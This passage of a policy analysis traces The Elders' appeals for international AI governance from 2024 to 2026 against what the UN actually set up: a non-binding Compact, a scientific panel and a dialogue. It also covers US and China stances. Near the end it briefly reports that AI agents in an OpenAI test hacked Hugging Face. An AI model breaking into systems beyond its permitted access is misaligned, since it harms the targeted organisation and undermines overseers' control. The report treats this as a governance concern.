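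These were the Advisory Body's first two recommendations. Governments weakened most of the others. They called on standards bodies to work together instead of creating a standards exchange. They asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a fund. They also asked him to propose an office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology in general, instead of an AI office. The Compact refers to the Advisory Body's idea for a fund, so the negotiators must have known of it before the final report came out, three days before the Compact.

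The Compact is not legally binding. Governments promised to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but agreed to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". It sets up no inspections or penalties and places no duties on companies. Progress depends largely on political pressure, including a high-level review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Kyiv Post reported concern that governments would not implement the Pact or its annexes. In TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity*, Louis Charbonneau of Human Rights Watch said that leaders still had to show they were willing to act on human rights.

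The Compact has no legal force, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any law, which matters a great deal for AI safety. The lack of legal force is less important for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, because the General Assembly can create both by its own decision.

### The October statement

On 21 October, The Elders urged governments to implement the Compact and called the panel and the dialogue "timely proposals". They welcomed the Advisory Body's recommendation that the UN play a "connecting role" among the many national and regional efforts on AI. Unlike Robinson in the summer, they did not ask for a safety body, and they did not mention that the Advisory Body had decided against one.

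They also changed a key sentence from their 2023 Seoul statement, in which they had written that AI poses an existential threat "without proper global regulation". In October, they changed the condition to "without proper global governance, supported by meaningful and enforceable regulation". They still wanted enforceable rules, but under the new wording these could be national laws that the UN helps to coordinate, rather than global ones. This reading fits the rest of the statement, in which The Elders praise regional, national and local initiatives and ask governments to harmonise them.

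The table compares what The Elders asked for during the year with what the UN decided.

| Request in 2024 | UN decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An international AI safety body (Robinson, summer) | The Advisory Body did not recommend one, and the Compact does not mention one | Not met |
| Binding rules agreed by all countries (Robinson, summer) | A non-binding Compact | Not met |
| A say for all countries (Robinson, summer) | A dialogue inside the UN and a panel with members from all regions | Met on paper |
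| Means for every state to build its own AI tools (Call to Action, September) | Encouragement for partnerships and a request for voluntary funding options | Partly met, with no money committed |
| A scientific panel and a global dialogue (October) | Governments had already agreed to both | Met before The Elders asked |

The Elders can claim little credit for the last row, because the Advisory Body had already proposed regular scientific assessment and a regular forum in December 2023, two months before the open letter. In their annual review, The Elders say their work in New York helped raise the profile of the Compact, which is a plausible but modest claim.

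### Retreat or realism?

The October statement looks like a retreat from Robinson's position a few months earlier, when she wrote that governments could not leave AI safety to voluntary agreements. She and her colleagues were now welcoming a package with no binding rules. The Advisory Body had said that nobody had made the case for an agency. The Elders had proposed one, and several of them had run international institutions, so they were well placed to answer, but they didn't try to.

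Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on human rights and technology policy, had supported the Advisory Body throughout the process but was more critical of the final report. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it complained that the members had dropped their plan to decide first which functions the world needed and then design institutions to perform them. It said the result felt like a "plug-in" to existing arrangements. It feared that the new bodies might be irrelevant in a crowded field, and wanted the UN to put more effort into common norms based on human rights.

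This criticism supports The Elders' demand for rules more than their call for an agency. Global Partners Digital also worried that a central AI office in New York would give campaign groups fewer chances to take part. A treaty-based agency controlled by governments could make that problem worse.

The case for realism is that no government backed The Elders' proposal, and they had no prospect of finding one that would that autumn. Governments had just agreed on a panel and a dialogue, and might still have failed to set them up. The UN AI Advisory Body cited the history of climate policy to argue that governments need a shared scientific understanding before they will accept a common policy. If so, a panel could be a step towards an agency. But this can take a long time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work in 1988, and governments did not conclude the Paris Agreement until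 2015.

Realism explains why The Elders supported the panel and the dialogue, but not why they stopped mentioning the agency. In the summer, Robinson praised the progress in Seoul while still asking for a safety body, and the group could have done the same in October. It had no vote to bargain with and little to lose by repeating the request. They may have wanted to avoid distracting governments from the Compact, but they have not explained the omission.

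## What have The Elders asked for since 2024, and what has the UN set up?

Since 2024 The Elders have named more harms from AI and become less specific about what the UN should do. In September 2025 they wanted the UN to link the many separate efforts on AI and to base common norms on human rights law. A year later they asked the United States and China to open negotiations. Meanwhile the UN set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can make rules.

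### September 2025: the UN as a connector

*Global cooperation in a fragmented world*, the group's policy paper on multilateralism, covers topics from Security Council reform to debt relief and gives AI about two pages. In it, The Elders ask the UN to "play a connecting role" in establishing norms "rooted in international human rights law", partly by carrying out the Compact. They do not propose an agency or an AI treaty.

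Human rights law has the practical advantage that most states have already accepted duties on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and need only apply them to AI. It is much less useful for the most capable models, because it has no rules for how a regulator should test whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen, or what to do if it could. It also binds governments, and mostly applies to companies through national law.

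These norms therefore do little about the gravest risk in the paper. The Elders write that they are alarmed by predictions from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction. The range comes from Hinton, who gave it on BBC radio in December 2024 for the next 30 years, a time limit that The Elders leave out. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction, was about 20%. The Elders merged these two personal judgements into one prediction.

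In the paper, The Elders advise willing states to go ahead without the rest in reforming the international system in general. In the pages on AI, they blame competition between the United States and China for holding back cooperation, but do not suggest that other states go ahead without those two.

### March 2026: a broader coalition

On 27 March 2026, five members of The Elders (Santos, Brundtland, Clark, Elbegdorj and Robinson) and 11 other people called on governments to manage AI for the public good. Austin, in *Mandela's Legacy in Action*, calls their statement the "London Call", though the text names no place. The signatories included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are better known for their work on AI's present social harms and military uses, also signed.

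The signatories want "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects, and they name weapons, human rights and the environment as urgent areas. The 2025 paper had contained one sentence on AI's use of energy and water. The signatories call biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic, but do not mention extinction or loss of control.

The Elders and their co-signatories argue most forcefully against common excuses for inaction, such as the claims that technology moves too quickly to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves. They propose no particular law or institution. They write that the UN "has an essential role" but do not describe that role. They also ask for a "more inclusive global dialogue" on AI governance, but do not mention that the UN was about to hold one.

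The call is close to a position of the whole group, since Santos signed it as chair and The Elders issued it as a media release, but only some of the members signed it.

### The programme page and autonomous weapons

By August 2026 The Elders had set a more definite goal on their AI web page, asking governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body" and to bring AI under the rule of law. Such a body would agree on standards and leave others to apply them, so it would be weaker than the inspecting agency proposed in 2023. The Elders do not say whether it would belong to the UN, which they name as one of several partners, along with companies, AI summits, safety institutes, scientists and "groups of countries seeking a fairer AI future".

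The Elders' clearest demand is for international law to govern military AI, including commercial systems that armed forces adopt. They also support a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

In September 2026, The Elders also cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement at an arms conference in Geneva that November.

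The conference partly met that demand. On 21 November, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Governments had been discussing the subject for 13 years, and there is no evidence that the forum changed the result.

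### September 2026: an appeal to Washington and Beijing

The Elders published their *AI Principles for Leaders* on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Its tone is harsher than that of their earlier calls. They write that the world's governments "have failed to assume their responsibility" to protect people from AI, and that some AI companies are "crying out" for stronger governance of their own work.

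Several of the principles concern the power of those companies, which earlier texts covered more briefly. The Elders want leaders to break up power that has become too concentrated. They argue that a leader cannot govern an industry while depending on it for advice, infrastructure, campaign support or promised jobs, and that states should not hand core functions to systems nobody can examine. A government could act on most of this without waiting for a treaty.

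The Elders say the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, "must take the lead in initiating the negotiation of international governance", with the aim of common safety standards. They give the UN no role in this request, and the principle on cooperation refers only to "international agreements". In 2023, they had instead wanted any willing country to start the process through the General Assembly.

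The change makes sense if nothing effective can happen without the United States and China. The drawback is that countries that build no advanced AI might join only after those two had settled the main terms. The Elders also want everyone affected by AI to have a part in decisions about it, but they do not explain how to combine that with a process led by the United States and China.

They cite the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and the limits on nuclear weapons, as proof that governments can agree on difficult things. Chemical weapons are arguably the best precedent for AI. The treaty banning them, in force since 1997, applies the same prohibition to the great powers as to everyone else, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. The United States and the Soviet Union made their own agreement on chemical weapons in 1990, before the wider treaty was finished.

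Robinson may have had this precedent in mind. Four days before the Principles appeared, she wrote an article for Time with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that carries out those inspections. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

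### Do The Elders want to slow AI down?

*From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) reports that the declaration Santos and Mukwege signed in July 2026 came from an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. The participants called on governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluations. They also wanted a ban on fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and stop it.

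Two months later, The Elders wrote in the Principles that the goal of cooperation on AI is to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial, "not to slow progress".

The two positions are compatible. A government can want safety standards without wanting delay for its own sake, and still accept delay when a model fails a test. The laureates also asked for the means to slow down together, which is different from demanding that developers slow down immediately. Even so, a diplomat reading the two texts would get different impressions of what the signatories wanted.

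The Principles are a better guide to the group's view than the declaration. The Elders put the declaration on their website and wrote that the two men were "honoured to participate", but they did not say that the group endorsed it. They have not explained why the two documents differ. They may have wanted to reassure governments that fear losing economic ground, since in the same principle they promise room for innovation and competition.

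If so, they were more cautious than some in the industry. In the week before the Principles appeared, several heads of leading AI companies had publicly called for slower development. The day after the Principles appeared, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets once a year and is open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments.

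Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so their work excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command systems, which are among the dangers The Elders stress most.

The panel presented its first assessment at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes the meeting's task as working out how to regulate a technology that is changing faster than the rules for it. Representatives of 170 countries took part, and the meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no binding commitments.

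Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) complain that scientists and diplomats still work separately. The panel presents its report to the Dialogue, but they want a formal channel to feed its evidence into the negotiations before the next meeting, in May 2027.

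They also want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing codes and standards, and they want a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to take part. These are modest requests, and the fund would do more for The Elders' aim of including every country than another general appeal. They go further on safety than the Principles, which do not specify what the common standards should contain. They want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and developers to publish their safety protocols.

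The panel gave its sternest warning on 21 September, the day The Elders published their Principles. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a commentary on that week at the UN, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". During an OpenAI test that summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. The panel responded without waiting for its next annual report, which is encouraging, but it has no power to question OpenAI, inspect its systems or require changes. Two days after the warning, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

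Guterres, who did more than any other official to put AI on the UN's agenda, steps down at the end of 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. In 2025, The Elders proposed that states nominate only women and limit the job to a single seven-year term. A Secretary-General who could not be re-elected would have less reason to fear a US or Chinese veto, which could matter a good deal for AI governance.

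### Why the United States objects, and what China supports

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

The Trump administration had already raised broader objections. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House complained that too many international efforts, including the UN's, promote burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, push cultural agendas at odds with American values, or reflect Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He listed a fixation on "so-called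 existential risk" among the dangers to progress and argued that sovereign nations should make their own choices.

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He also promoted what he calls "Super Intelligence" (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

These objections are strongest against a regulator in which every state has one vote, and weak against the Scientific Panel, which has no regulatory power. The administration has also been willing to involve the UN for purposes it supports. In September 2025 Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

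China voted for the panel, in keeping with its support for the Compact. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Supporting the UN has required little of China so far, since neither new body can inspect a Chinese laboratory or limit what it builds. China's response to a proposal for inspections would be a much better test of its commitment.

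### The leaders' letter and the US–China talks

In the same week in September, leaders of 22 countries and institutions published a joint letter on AI, an initiative led by Finland and Norway. El Pregonero's *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026) names leaders from Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories want humans to supervise AI, and they ask the UN's member states to establish common rules. This request gives member states a clearer task than The Elders' Principles do.

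The Principles cannot have prompted the letter, because both came out on the same day and the letter's sponsors must have needed time to gather so many signatures. There is also no evidence that The Elders' earlier appeals prompted it.

El Pregonero's list of signatories includes neither the United States nor China. The signatories still have some leverage because AI companies want to sell in their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, which they could do without American or Chinese consent. The European Union is large enough for such a threat to matter. But companies could still train dangerous models elsewhere, and governments that barred them would lose access to their products.

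The two absent powers, the United States and China, have begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). This is closer to what The Elders requested in the Principles than anything at the UN, although a dialogue is not yet a negotiation on safety standards.

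Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
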